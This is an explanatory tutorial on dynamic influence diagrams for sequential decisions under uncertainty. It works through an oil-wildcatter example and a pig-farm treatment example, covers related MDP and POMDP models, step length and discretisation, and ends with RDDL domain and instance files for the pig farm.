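# Dynamic influence diagrams: building, compiling and solving models of sequential decisions under uncertainty

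## What a dynamic influence diagram is

A dynamic influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem that unfolds over time. Its nodes stand for uncertain quantities, the decision maker's choices and the numbers that score the outcome. Its arrows show how these depend on one another and what the decision maker knows at each choice. Every variable has a time index, and the same group of nodes usually repeats at each time step, such as each month of a treatment or each hour of running a reservoir. With tables of probabilities and utilities attached, the graph is a complete mathematical statement of the problem, and a computer can use it to work out what to do in every situation the model covers.

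Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the branch of operations research that applies probability and utility theory to practical choices. A dynamic influence diagram adds repetition over time to an ordinary one but keeps the same rules, so a problem with a single decision is enough to show how they work.

### Nodes and arrows

An influence diagram has three kinds of node. A chance node, by convention drawn as an oval, stands for something uncertain that the decision maker does not choose, such as the amount of oil under a piece of land. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, stands for a choice from a fixed set of options. A utility node (also called a value node or reward node), drawn as a diamond, holds a number that scores the outcome, such as a cost or a profit. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the total utility is their sum. The arrows may not form a loop, and no arrow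 leaves a utility node.

An arrow's meaning depends on the node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities at that node depend on the value at the arrow's tail. The modeller supplies a conditional probability table, with one distribution for every combination of values of the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). An arrow into a utility node means that the score is a function of the value at the tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the decision maker knows the value at the tail when choosing. The modeller supplies no table for a decision node, since the solver has to find the choice.

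An information arc shows what is known when a decision is made, though newcomers tend to misread it as a cause. An arrow from a weather forecast to the decision to take an umbrella means only that the forecast is available in time, and the best choice may ignore it. The direction of the other arrows matters more than it does in a purely descriptive model. In *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, Jensen and Nielsen (2013) point out that the arrows in a probability model without decisions may run against the direction of cause, provided the joint distribution is right. Once the model contains actions, their effects travel along the arrows, so an arrow that points the wrong way gives wrong predictions of what an action will do.

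### One decision: the oil wildcatter

A standard example is the oil wildcatter, a prospector who must decide whether to drill at a site without knowing what lies beneath it. *An integrated approach to solving influence diagrams and finite-horizon partially observable decision processes* (Hansen, 2021) gives a version with full tables, in which the prospector decides whether to pay for a seismic test and whether to drill. Suppose at first that the prospector has already paid for the test, so only the drilling decision remains.

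The diagram has four nodes. Oil is a chance node with the values dry, wet and soaking. Seismic result is a chance node with the values closed, open and diffuse, which are reflection patterns that suggest a lot of oil, some oil and little oil, respectively. Drill is the decision node, and Profit is the utility node. An arrow runs from Oil to Seismic result because the amount of oil affects the reading. Another runs from Seismic result to Drill because the prospector sees the reading before choosing. Oil and Drill both have arrows into Profit. There is no arrow from Oil to Drill because the prospector must decide without knowing how much oil there is, which makes the problem hard.

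| Oil | Probability | Closed | Open | Diffuse | Profit if drilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −70 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50 |
| Soaking | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 200 |

The three middle columns give the probability of each seismic result for each state of the ground. Leaving the site alone yields a profit of 0.

### Policies, strategies and expected utility

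A policy is a rule for one decision that gives a choice for every state of the information the decision may use. Here the information is the seismic result, which has three values. The prospector has two options for each value, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies, such as "drill unless the result is diffuse". A strategy is a set of policies, one for every decision in the diagram, so if there is only one decision, a strategy is a single policy.

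The expected utility of a strategy is the average score it would earn, with each possible course of events weighted by its probability. Write Δ for the strategy and δ for the policies in it. Then

EU(Δ) = Σ [ ∏ P(c | parents of C) × ∏ δ(d | information at D) ] × [ Σ u(parents of U) ]

The outer sum runs over every joint assignment of values to the chance and decision variables. For each assignment, the first product multiplies together one entry from the probability table of each chance node C. The second product does the same for each decision node D, treating its policy as a table with a 1 for the option the policy picks and a 0 for the rest. Together, the two products give the probability of that assignment under the strategy. The last bracket adds up the values of the utility nodes. An optimal strategy is one that maximizes expected utility.

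For "drill unless diffuse", every assignment that contradicts the policy contributes 0 because the policy's entry is 0, and the diffuse cases contribute 0 because leaving the site alone earns nothing. Six terms remain. A closed result contributes 0.5 × 0.1 × (−70) + 0.3 × 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 200 = 21. An open result contributes 0.5 × 0.3 × (−70) + 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 200 = 11.5. The expected utility is therefore 32.5, the highest of the eight policies. Drilling whatever the result has an expected utility of 20, because the diffuse cases then contribute −12.5, and drilling only on a closed result has an expected utility of 21.

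### The diagram and the decision tree

The older way to set out such a problem is a decision tree, which draws every possible sequence of events as a separate path from root to leaf. The wildcatter's tree branches first on the three seismic results, then on the two options, then on the three states of the ground, which makes 18 paths. Because the result comes first, the analyst must supply the probability of each result and then the probability of each state of the ground given that result. A geologist can more easily say which results a dry or a soaking site tends to give. Bayes' rule converts the geologist's probabilities into the ones the tree needs. For example, a closed result has probability 0.24 and lowers the probability of a dry site from 0.5 to about 0.21. An influence diagram uses the geologist's probabilities directly, and the solver does the conversion.

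At this size the diagram saves little, since its tables also hold 18 numbers (three for the oil, nine for the test and six for the profit). It saves more as the problem grows. Suppose the prospector can take several seismic readings, all equally accurate and each depending only on the ground. Each further reading multiplies the number of paths in the tree by three, but adds only one node, two arrows and nine numbers to the diagram. With ten readings, the tree has 354,294 paths and the diagram's tables hold 99 numbers.

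The diagram describes the problem compactly, but the solution may still be enormous. The table for a policy that uses all ten readings separately has 59,049 rows, one for each combination of results. Much of the research on solving influence diagrams is about how to avoid writing out such a table.

Trees also keep an advantage when different choices lead to different sets of possible events. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, describe an electricity company that may build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none, and may first test the components of the advanced design. A tree leaves out what cannot happen, such as a test result when the company ran no test, and has 21 paths. An influence diagram gives every variable a value in every case, so the test needs an extra value meaning "no result", and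 expanding the diagram into a tree yields 144 paths. Adding this value is harmless when there is one optional test, but Jensen and Nielsen find that the approach breaks down when several tests are available in any order, because each decision node must then list all the tests and each observation node all their possible results. Problems that repeat the same step suffer less from this, which is one reason influence diagrams suit them.

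### Where the diagrams came from

Decision analysts invented the influence diagram because their decision trees had grown too large. In 1973 the Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to measure the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected there. People who took part later recalled in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that the region had too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The group wanted a smaller tree with fewer probability estimates, and found that the new diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. Bielza and colleagues credit Miller with the graphical convention and Howard with the name.

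The founding paper is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (1981), which the journal *Decision Analysis* reprinted in 2005. It presents the diagram as a formal description that computers can process and people with little technical training can read. For some years, though, computers solved a diagram by first converting it into a decision tree. Olmsted devised a way to solve the diagram directly, and Shachter published the first algorithm for doing so in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986).

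The dynamic form can reasonably be dated to 1990, when Tatman and Shachter published *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams*. Mathematical models of repeated decisions were already decades old. The paper added a way to draw these problems as influence diagrams and still solve them one stage at a time, a technique called dynamic programming. It introduced the super value node, which combines the scores from separate parts of a problem so that dynamic programming can run on the diagram itself.

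### Several decisions and perfect recall

The wildcatter must also decide whether to test before drilling. The test costs 10. Skipping it gives no information, which Hansen represents by making all three results equally likely whatever the amount of oil. Without the test, the best choice is to drill, for an expected profit of 20. With the test, it is to drill unless the result is diffuse, for an expected profit of 32.5 − 10 = 22.5. The optimal strategy is therefore to test. All of the test's value comes from its effect on the drilling decision, since it does not change the amount of oil. It raises the expected profit from drilling by 12.5, which is more than it costs. A solver can find this strategy only by considering the two decisions together.

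When the prospector decides whether to drill, he remembers whether he ordered the test. This is an example of perfect recall, also called no-forgetting, which is the assumption that every decision can use all earlier observations and choices. A second assumption is that the decisions have a fixed order in time. The information available at each decision then consists of the information available at the previous one, the choice made there, and anything observed since. Under these assumptions there is always an optimal deterministic strategy, so the solver only has to search policies that pick one option in each situation.

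Authors draw perfect recall differently, which can mislead readers. Hansen omits the arrows that the assumption implies, to keep the diagram uncluttered. Lauritzen and Nilsson (2001), in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, draw all of them, because they also want to model decision makers with limited memory, who can use only what has an arrow into the decision. If a diagram has no arrow from January's test to March's decision, the decision maker has forgotten the test under Lauritzen and Nilsson's convention but still remembers it under Hansen's.

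Perfect recall is a natural assumption for a single careful decision maker, but it can make a problem very large. *Sequential Decisions*, part of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artint.info, gives a small example with two yes-or-no decisions: whether to check for smoke after a possible report of people leaving a building, and whether to call the fire department. The first decision can use one yes-or-no piece of information and the second can use three, which gives 4 × 256 = 1,024 strategies. With a yes-or-no test and a yes-or-no treatment every month, there are 2²³ possible histories, more than eight million, by the decision in the twelfth month.

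Some of that history may be irrelevant, and the graph often shows which parts. In Jensen and Nielsen's simplified poker game, a player remembers eight facts when he makes his last decision. Two of them, his own earlier hands, are irrelevant once he knows his present hand. The number of cards he exchanged does matter, although it has no effect on his opponent's cards. She saw the exchange before she decided to call, so he must remember it to infer correctly what her call implies about her hand.

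### Related models

Once the decision maker has fixed a strategy, each policy works as one more conditional probability table, and the chance and decision nodes together form a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a loop-free directed graph of uncertain variables, each with a probability table conditional on its parents. The product of these tables is the joint distribution of the variables. A dynamic Bayesian network models a process over time. Its variables are indexed by time, and the same tables usually describe every transition from one step to the next. It can describe how a disease progresses and what a series of tests reveals about it, but it has no decisions or utilities. A dynamic influence diagram is roughly a dynamic Bayesian network with these added.

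A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choices in which the decision maker sees the state of the world at every step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that, given the present state, the future doesn't depend on the past. *Decision Processes*, from artint.info, gives the example of Sam, who decides each weekend whether to party or relax, knowing whether he is healthy or sick. If he is healthy, his chance of being sick the next weekend is 30% if he parties and 5% if he relaxes. His health and choices on earlier weekends don't affect these chances.

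In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision maker cannot observe the state directly. At each step, they receive an observation that depends on the state but does not reveal it with certainty, as when a farmer must decide whether to treat a pig after an unreliable test. Earlier observations still matter because they provide evidence about the hidden state. The decision maker can summarize them all in a belief, the probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far. For example, the wildcatter's belief after a closed result is about 0.21 for dry, 0.38 for wet and 0.42 for soaking. The belief is a sufficient summary of the history, so a decision maker who knows it can choose as well as one who remembers every observation.

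Both processes can be drawn as influence diagrams. In an MDP's diagram, an information arc runs from each state to the decision at the same step. In a POMDP's diagram, that arc starts at the observation instead, and no arc runs from a state to a decision. Hansen notes that every POMDP with a finite horizon (a fixed number of steps) is a special case of an influence diagram. Influence diagrams can also directly represent observations that arrive late, actions whose effects take several steps to appear, and rewards that depend on more than the current state, all of which are awkward to express in the standard POMDP form. They can also split the state into separate variables, each with only a few arcs, whereas a classic POMDP has one large state variable.

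The difference is partly one of tradition. Influence diagram researchers have mostly computed policies based on past observations, while POMDP researchers have computed policies based on beliefs. Van Gerven and Díez (2010) even describe POMDPs and limited-memory dynamic influence diagrams as almost the same type of model with two types of policy.

Many computer scientists call an influence diagram a "decision network" and its dynamic form a "dynamic decision network". The second term can be narrower. In artint.info's *Dynamic Decision Networks*, the decision maker observes all the variables that describe the current state, so the model is an MDP with its state split into parts. The same textbook uses "policy" for a rule covering every decision, which is a strategy in the sense defined above, and calls the rule for a single decision a "decision function".

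### The order of work

A modeller usually starts a dynamic influence diagram by laying out a single time step, including its variables, decisions and scores, and the arrows that connect it to the next step. The modeller then builds a model for a particular case from this general pattern by supplying the objects involved, the numbers, the starting state and the horizon.

The next step is compilation, which translates the diagram into a structure that a solver can use. *A POMDP approach to influence diagram evaluation* distinguishes indirect methods, which convert the diagram into another structure, such as a decision tree or a Bayesian network, from direct methods, which simplify the diagram itself by removing one node or variable at a time. With a direct method, compiling and solving are largely the same step. Both kinds of method return a strategy and its expected utility.

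The strategy then needs checking, because a solver can guarantee at most that the strategy is the best one for the model it was given. If the wildcatter's table overstates the accuracy of the seismic test, the solver will still finish and recommend buying the test.

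## Laying out one time step and repeating it

Laying out a time step means choosing how long it lasts, which variables describe the situation, which of them the decision maker sees, how many decisions fall within the step, where costs and rewards attach, and which arrows cross to the next step. These choices build on one another. A pig farm problem small enough to check by hand illustrates them.

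### The pig-farm example

In an example from Lauritzen and Nilsson, a breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it. Each month before the sale, a vet tests the pig for a disease and may then inject it with a drug, so there are three decisions. In a shorter version with two decisions, the breeder may treat the pig in months 1 and 2, each time after a test, and sells it in month 3.

The pig is ill in month 1 with probability 0.1, and each injection costs 100 Danish kroner. The other numbers depend on the pig's health.

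| Health this month | Test is positive | Ill next month if untreated | Ill next month if treated | Price if sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1000 |
| Ill | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 300 |

The drug halves a healthy pig's risk of falling ill and raises an ill pig's chance of recovery from 0.1 to 0.5. The test misses one ill pig in five and gives a false positive for one healthy pig in ten.

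If the farmer never treats, the probability of illness rises to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 in month 2 and 0.389 in month 3. The expected sale price is then 1000 − 700 × 0.389 = 727.7. One more month without treatment lowers it to 669, the value Lauritzen and Nilsson give for never treating in their four-month version.

### How long a step lasts

A step should be short enough for the decision maker to respond to every change that matters. The time between decisions often determines its length. The vet visits the pig once a month, so a step is a month. *A Markovian Model for Carcinoid Tumors* (van Gerven and Díez, 2010) uses a step of three months because patients return to the clinic at that interval and doctors can adjust chemotherapy only then.

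The available data may instead limit the choice of step length. *Cost-effectiveness of MLC601 in post-stroke functional recovery compared with placebo* describes a model with three-month steps, although the trials recorded patients' condition only every six months after month 6. The modellers had to assume that the same probabilities held in both halves of each six-month gap. *A Systematic Review of Methods and Study Quality of Economic Evaluations* found steps ranging from four weeks to a year in models of schizophrenia alone.

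Step length is also sometimes chosen by habit. Most researchers who compute treatment policies for sepsis from hospital records use four-hour steps, following an influential 2018 paper. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. On hourly data, the policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps had estimated survival rates of 95.8% and 96.3%, compared with 93.3% for the eight-hour policy and 94.1% for the doctors' own treatment. The evidence for shorter steps in sepsis is suggestive at best, because the confidence intervals overlap and the pattern disappeared when Sun and Tang changed how the learning method estimated the doctors' habits.

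Changing the step changes the numbers too. A dose level that means 250 to 500 ml of fluid in a one-hour step has to mean 1,000 to 2,000 ml in a four-hour step. Probabilities need more care. A common formula converts a probability p over a period T into a probability p′ over a period t:

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

*Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries* notes that the formula assumes a constant risk, but it can fail even when the risk is constant. For an untreated healthy pig, it turns a monthly risk of 0.2 into a two-month risk of 0.36. That is the probability that the pig falls ill at some point during the two months. The probability that it is ill at the end is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34, because some pigs recover before then. The formula also fails when a patient can leave a state in several ways, such as by developing cancer or by dying, as *Transformation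 of Transition Rates and Probabilities in Discrete-Time Markov Chains* (Chhatwal and Elbasha, 2011) demonstrates with a liver disease model. A modeller can safely lengthen a step by applying the whole transition table repeatedly, as in the pig calculation. Shortening a step requires a table that reproduces the original when applied repeatedly, and for some tables none exists.

### What goes inside a step

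The state variables come first. Together they should hold everything about the present that affects the future. The pig model needs only one, the pig's health. The carcinoid model has several, including the patient's general health, the mass of the tumour and its response to treatment. Each variable should have arrows only from those that affect it directly, because a probability table grows exponentially with the number of parents (Kjærulff and Madsen, *Probabilistic Networks*, 2013).

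Sometimes an extra variable within the step makes the others easier to describe. In an example from artint.info, a robot brings coffee to Sam. Whether the robot still has the coffee and whether Sam still wants some both depend on whether the delivery succeeded. If these two variables had separate tables and no link between them, the model would allow Sam to be satisfied while the robot still held his coffee. Adding a "coffee delivered" variable with arrows into both prevents this.

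The modeller then marks what the decision maker sees before each choice. The farmer sees the test result but not the pig's health, so the information arc starts at the test. When the data are summaries, timing within the step matters. Sun and Tang combine all the measurements from one time window and use them to inform the treatment in the next. If the treatment came from the same window, some measurements could have been taken after the treatment they were supposed to guide.

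A step may contain several decisions. If the farmer had to pay for the test, he would decide each month whether to test and then whether to treat. An arrow would run from the testing decision to the test result, and another from the result to the treatment decision. The result would need a third value, "not tested". Van Gerven and Díez regard allowing several decisions per step as an important reason to choose a dynamic influence diagram over a POMDP, whose standard form has one action per step. A POMDP modeller could split each month into a testing step and a treatment step, but the model would be longer and would need different rules for odd and even steps.

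Finally, each cost or reward attaches to the variables that determine it. The cost of an injection depends only on the treatment decision, and the sale price only on the pig's health in the last month. A reward may depend on the state at the start of a step, at its end, or both. In the carcinoid model, a quarter of a year in normal health is worth 0.214 quality-adjusted life years, a unit that combines length and quality of life.

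Some rewards build up during a step, so a patient who dies halfway through a quarter should not receive the full quarter's reward. Health economists often apply a half-cycle correction, which effectively assumes that every change happens in the middle of the step. *Markov with discontinuities* reports a dispute over whether to replace it with the life-table method, which averages the probabilities of being in each state at the start and end of the step. This choice matters less as the step gets shorter.

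### The pig-farm diagram, node by node

Month 1 has four nodes:

- Health 1 is a chance node with the values ill and healthy. It has no parents, and its table holds the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.
- Test 1 is a chance node with the values positive and negative and an arrow from Health 1.
- Treat 1 is a decision node with the options treat and leave, and an information arc from Test 1.
- Cost 1 is a utility node with an arrow from Treat 1. Its value is −100 for treat and 0 for leave.

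Month 2 repeats these nodes as Health 2, Test 2, Treat 2 and Cost 2. The only difference is that Health 2 has arrows from Health 1 and Treat 1, so its table gives the probability of illness for each of the four combinations of health and treatment in month 1. Month 3 has only Health 3, with arrows from Health 2 and Treat 2, and the utility node Price, with an arrow from Health 3. The diagram has ten nodes and eleven arrows.

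To show perfect recall explicitly, we would add information arcs from Test 1 and Treat 1 to Treat 2. If the farmer has limited memory and keeps no records, the diagram needs only the existing eleven arcs.

### Order, stationarity and unrolling

All the nodes with the same time index form a time slice. Arrows may run within a slice or forward to a later one, but never back. A model is of order k if no arrow spans more than k steps. Leaving aside the arrows that perfect recall implies, the pig diagram is a first-order model, since each month's health depends only on the month before. If an injection also affected health two months later, an arrow from Treat 1 to Health 3 would make the model second-order. The modeller could make it first-order again by adding a variable to month 2 that records whether the pig had an injection in month 1.

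A first-order model is stationary if every slice after the first has the same arrows, probabilities and utilities. The modeller then needs to specify only a first-slice model, or prior model, which describes the starting state, and a transition model, which describes one later slice and its links to the slice before. Unrolling copies the later slice until the model reaches its horizon.

gamma-opt's *Pig Breeding*, a tutorial for a software package called Decision Programming, shows unrolling as a loop in a computer program. The program first creates the pig's health in the first month. Each pass through the loop adds a test, a treatment decision, its cost and the next month's health, and the sale price follows after the last pass. Two passes produce the ten nodes above, and eleven passes produce a year-long model with 46. The sale makes the last month an exception to strict stationarity,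 as often happens in problems with a definite end.

Every time step can have the same nodes and arrows but different numbers in its tables. Vomlel and Kratochvíl (2017), in *Solving the Goddard problem by an influence diagram*, model a rocket that must reach a given altitude on as little fuel as possible. Every segment of the climb has the same nodes for speed, mass, thrust and fuel use. But the air thins as the rocket rises, so a given thrust has a different effect in each segment. The model is therefore not stationary, and each segment needs its own tables.

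Authors also count the horizon differently. Artint.info counts actions, which gives the pig example a horizon of two, while van Gerven and Díez count slices, which gives three.

### Adding up utility over time

The total utility usually gives less weight to later slices. If U_t is the utility in slice t, counting from zero, then

U = U_0 + γU_1 + γ²U_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives every time slice equal weight, which is reasonable for a pig the farmer sells within three months.

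The discount factor must match the length of the time step. Van Gerven and Díez start from a yearly factor of 0.95, which becomes 0.95^(1/4), or about 0.987, per quarter. At that rate, a reward ten years away keeps 60% of its value. If a modeller applied 0.95 to every quarter, the same reward would keep only 13%, and the solver would favour treatments with quick benefits.

When the horizon is infinite, a discount factor below 1 keeps the total utility finite, so strategies can still be compared. It also limits the error from stopping a calculation early. If u is the largest possible utility in one slice, everything from slice κ onward is worth at most γ^κ u/(1 − γ). This bound can be loose. With the quarterly factor above and 40 slices, it is about 47 times u. Van Gerven and Díez still stopped at 40 slices because few patients with this cancer survive ten years.

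Adding up utilities works for quantities such as cost, fuel and travel time, but not directly for a goal such as making a patient's worst month as good as possible, which depends on a single month's value rather than the total. For such a goal, the modeller can add a variable that tracks the worst value so far and assign it a utility only at the final step.

### The Markov condition and missing variables

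A first-order model relies on the Markov condition, which gives MDPs their name. Under this condition, once the present state and action are known, the past gives no further information about the next state. The condition applies to the full state, including its hidden parts, so it can hold for the pig even though past test results still help the farmer.

To look for a missing variable, a modeller can imagine two cases with the same present state but different histories, and consider whether their futures should differ. Suppose the model leaves out the pig's health and treats the latest test result as the state. If an untreated pig tests positive in month 2 and is tested again in month 3, the probability of another positive is 0.68 if the month 1 test was also positive, but 0.58 if it was negative. The probabilities differ because two positives in a row are stronger evidence of illness than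 one, so the latest result alone is not an adequate state. Once the state includes the pig's health, the month 1 result no longer affects the prediction.

With enough records, a modeller can make the same comparison on data. They group cases by present state and action, split each group by what happened one step earlier, and test whether the outcomes are independent of that earlier step, for example with a chi-squared test. If the state is hidden, the modeller can instead fit a second model with arrows from two steps back and check whether it predicts new cases better. A difference may mean that a variable is missing, but it can also arise because the probabilities drift over time, so the modeller should compare early and late records as well.

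There may be more than one way to repair the model. Van Gerven and Díez include two memory variables, which carry a summary of the past forward. One records recent chemotherapy, and the other records whether the patient has ever had severe bone-marrow depression, a dangerous side effect. They note that without these, the model would need hidden variables for the patient's response to chemotherapy and susceptibility to the side effect. Choosing values and probabilities for those hidden variables may be just as hard.

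### Turning continuous quantities into a grid

In the pig example, health has two values, but height, speed and mass vary continuously. Exact methods for influence diagrams with continuous variables cover only special cases, so modellers usually discretise, replacing the continuous range with a finite set of values. The resulting error is easiest to judge on a problem with a known answer.

Vomlel (2017), in *Solving the Brachistochrone Problem by an Influence Diagram*, uses a problem that Johann Bernoulli posed in 1696. A bead slides without friction from one point to a lower one, and the task is to find the curve that gets it there fastest. Vomlel places the finish 10 metres across and 5 metres down. The "time step" here is a stretch of horizontal distance, 0.25 metres long, so the path has 40 segments. The state is the bead's height, in steps of 0.1 metres, and the decision is how far the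 path rises or falls over the next segment. The new height is the old height plus this change, with probability 1. Each segment's score is its travel time, which the solver minimises:

time = 2 × length of segment / (speed at start + speed at end)

A bead that has dropped a distance d from rest moves at √(2gd), where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

The optimal path is part of a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel. With the constants in Vomlel's program, the descent along it takes about 1.80 seconds, compared with 2.26 for a straight slope. The path dips to 5.17 metres below the start and then climbs to the finish. A grid with 0.1-metre spacing doesn't include that exact depth, but Vomlel's solution still lies close to the cycloid, and smaller steps in both directions bring it closer.

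A finer grid of states does not help if the choices remain coarse. In *A Dynamic Programming Approach for the Brachistochrone Problem*, Alessi, Bacci and colleagues solved a version with a 10-metre drop over 10 metres. In one set of runs, the path could move up to eight grid cells at a time in each direction, and in the other, only to a neighbouring grid point.

| Grid | Moves of up to eight cells (seconds) | Moves to neighbours only (seconds) |
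|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 1.8477 | 1.8973 |
| 100 × 100 | 1.8440 | 1.8968 |
| 500 × 500 | 1.8435 | 1.8968 |
| True optimum | 1.8430 | 1.8430 |

With moves to neighbours only, the path can run horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, and smaller cells add no new angles. Even with the larger set of moves, most of the gain from adding points comes early. Going from 100 to 500 points per side saved half a millisecond of travel time and raised the computing time from 2 seconds to more than 4 minutes.

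Vomlel chose steps that always land the bead on the grid, but the rocket's speed and mass usually fall between grid values. In *Solving Trajectory Optimization Problems by Influence Diagrams*, Vomlel and Kratochvíl (2017) divide the probability between the two nearest grid values so that the average equals the calculated value. If the grid has speeds of 30 and 40 and the calculation gives 37, the table assigns probability 0.3 to 30 and 0.7 to 40. This makes a predictable system slightly random. The rocket's computed speed and mass stayed close to the known optimum, but the thrust oscillated, and they had to balance the numbers of speed, mass and thrust values to limit this. They warn that the balance needs more study before anyone relies on the method where the optimum is unknown.

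### Common layout errors

A step that is too long removes chances to react. Suppose the pig farmer's step were two months, with one test at the start and one choice that applies to both months. The best strategy would be to treat after a positive test, at a cost of 200, and its expected utility would be 736. With monthly steps, the farmer can leave the pig alone in month 1 and treat it in month 2 only if the second test is positive, which has an expected utility of 764. To check for this problem, the modeller can halve the step, convert the probabilities and solve again. If the expected utility or the recommended first action changes noticeably, the original step was too long.

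Counting a reward twice often produces an impossible total. The pig can earn at least 300 − 200 = 100 and at most 1,000. If the modeller attaches the sale price to the pig's health in all three months, never treating appears to earn 2,469. Smaller mistakes can leave the total within this range, so it also helps to work out one simple strategy by hand. Treating in both months should earn 690.8, but the computer will return 490.8 if the modeller has charged for each injection in both the cost node and the sale price.

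An information arc from something the decision maker has not yet observed makes the results too good. The first treatment affects the pig's health in month 2 and therefore the second test, so an arc from Test 2 to Treat 1 creates a forbidden loop and is easy to catch. An arc from Health 1 to Treat 1 creates no loop, and van Gerven and Díez note that their algorithms accept policies that depend on unobservable variables, although nobody could follow them. If both treatment decisions have arcs from the pig's true health, the best expected utility rises to 779, which a farmer who has only the test cannot reach. The error is also visible in the policy, which is to treat the pig "if it is ill" instead of "if the test is positive".

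## Writing a template and filling it in for each case

The pig-farm diagram describes a single pig. Without a template, a farmer with three pigs would have to draw the diagram and enter every probability three times, then do so again for each new pig. In a template, the modeller describes once how any pig falls ill, recovers and responds to treatment. A short separate description, called the instance, lists the pigs on a particular farm. A program combines the template and the instance into an ordinary dynamic influence diagram.

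The Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, or RDDL (pronounced "riddle"), is a language for writing such templates. Scott Sanner described it in 2010, and ICAPS (2011), a conference on automated planning, switched its probabilistic planning competition to RDDL the following year. *Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL* (Sanner, 2018) gives two examples of problems with PPDDL, an earlier language for the same purpose. A PPDDL modeller would have to list all 729 joint moves for six lifts that can each go up, go down or stay. PPDDL also could not express a wildfire in which many cells of a map may catch fire independently in the same step.

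*pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022) introduced a Python program that reads RDDL files and simulates the problems they describe. The examples below use its slightly changed version of RDDL.

### The domain file

The template goes in a domain file. Here is one for the pig farm:

```
domain pig_farm {
  types { pig : object; };

  pvariables {
    PRIOR(pig)    : { non-fluent, real, default = 0.1 };
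    SALE-MONTH    : { non-fluent, int, default = 3 };
    month         : { state-fluent, int, default = 0 };
    ill(pig)      : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    positive(pig) : { observ-fluent, bool };
    treat(pig)    : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
  };

  cpfs {
    month' = month + 1;
    ill'(?p) =
      if (month == 0) then Bernoulli(PRIOR(?p))
      else if (ill(?p) ^ treat(?p)) then Bernoulli(0.5)
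      else if (ill(?p)) then Bernoulli(0.9)
      else if (treat(?p)) then Bernoulli(0.1)
      else Bernoulli(0.2);
    positive(?p) =
      if (ill'(?p)) then Bernoulli(0.8) else Bernoulli(0.1);
  };

  reward = (sum_{?p : pig}
    [ (month == SALE-MONTH) * (1000 - 700 * ill(?p))
      - 100 * treat(?p) ]);

  action-preconditions {
    forall_{?p : pig}
      [ treat(?p) => ((month >= 1) ^ (month < SALE-MONTH)) ];
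  };
}
```

The types block names the kinds of object in the problem, here only pigs. The next block declares the parameterised variables, each of which stands for a family of ordinary variables, so `ill(pig)` stands for one health variable per pig. RDDL calls its variables "fluents" and has five kinds of them.

| Kind | RDDL name | Role | On the pig farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | non-fluent | Stays the same throughout | Risk of illness at the start, month of sale |
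| State | state-fluent | Carries the situation from one step to the next | Health, month |
| Observation | observ-fluent | Shows the decision maker something about a hidden state | Test result |
| Action | action-fluent | Holds a choice | Treatment |
| Intermediate | interm-fluent | Holds a value calculated within a step | None |

States, observations and intermediates become chance nodes, and actions become decision nodes. The diagram has an arrow between two variables if one appears in the other's rule, so the modeller doesn't draw the arrows.

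The declarations determine the information arcs. In pyRDDLGym, the decision maker sees only the declared observation variables, or the whole state if the domain declares none. A modeller who forgot to declare the test result would therefore reveal every pig's true health, the error that raised the expected utility to 779 in the previous section.

The block headed `cpfs` holds the conditional probability functions, which replace the probability tables. A prime marks a value at the next step, `?p` stands for any pig, `^` means "and", and `Bernoulli(0.9)` is true with probability 0.9. The rule for `ill'(?p)` contains the four probabilities from the pig-farm table. It also has a line for the start, which the next subsection explains.

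Intermediate variables are useful when one chance event, like the coffee delivery in the previous section, affects several others. If a cold spell raised every pig's risk, for example, all the pigs' rules would refer to a single intermediate variable, `cold`. *Fighting Wildfires*, a tutorial on RDDL, recommends this approach but warns that few existing planning programs support intermediate variables.

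The reward is the utility for one step. In arithmetic, true counts as 1 and false as 0, so `1000 - 700 * ill(?p)` gives a sale price of 1000 for a healthy pig and 300 for an ill one.

Preconditions restrict the choices. The one above rules out injections before month 1 and in the month of sale. By default, when a planner breaks a precondition, Taitler and colleagues' program prints a warning, replaces the forbidden action with its default value and continues. Taitler and colleagues advise modellers to make the probability functions handle illegal actions as well.

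A domain can also have a termination block, which pyRDDLGym added because the original language allowed only problems of fixed length. The block lists conditions, such as a robot hitting a wall, and the run ends as soon as any of them is true. The pig farm doesn't need a termination block because the farmer always sells in the same month.

### The constants and the instance

A second file contains the details of one case:

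```
non-fluents three_pigs_data {
  domain = pig_farm;
  objects { pig : {p1, p2, p3}; };
  non-fluents { SALE-MONTH = 3; };
}

instance three_pigs {
  domain = pig_farm;
  non-fluents = three_pigs_data;
  init-state { month = 0; };
  max-nondef-actions = pos-inf;
  horizon = 4;
  discount = 1.0;
}
```

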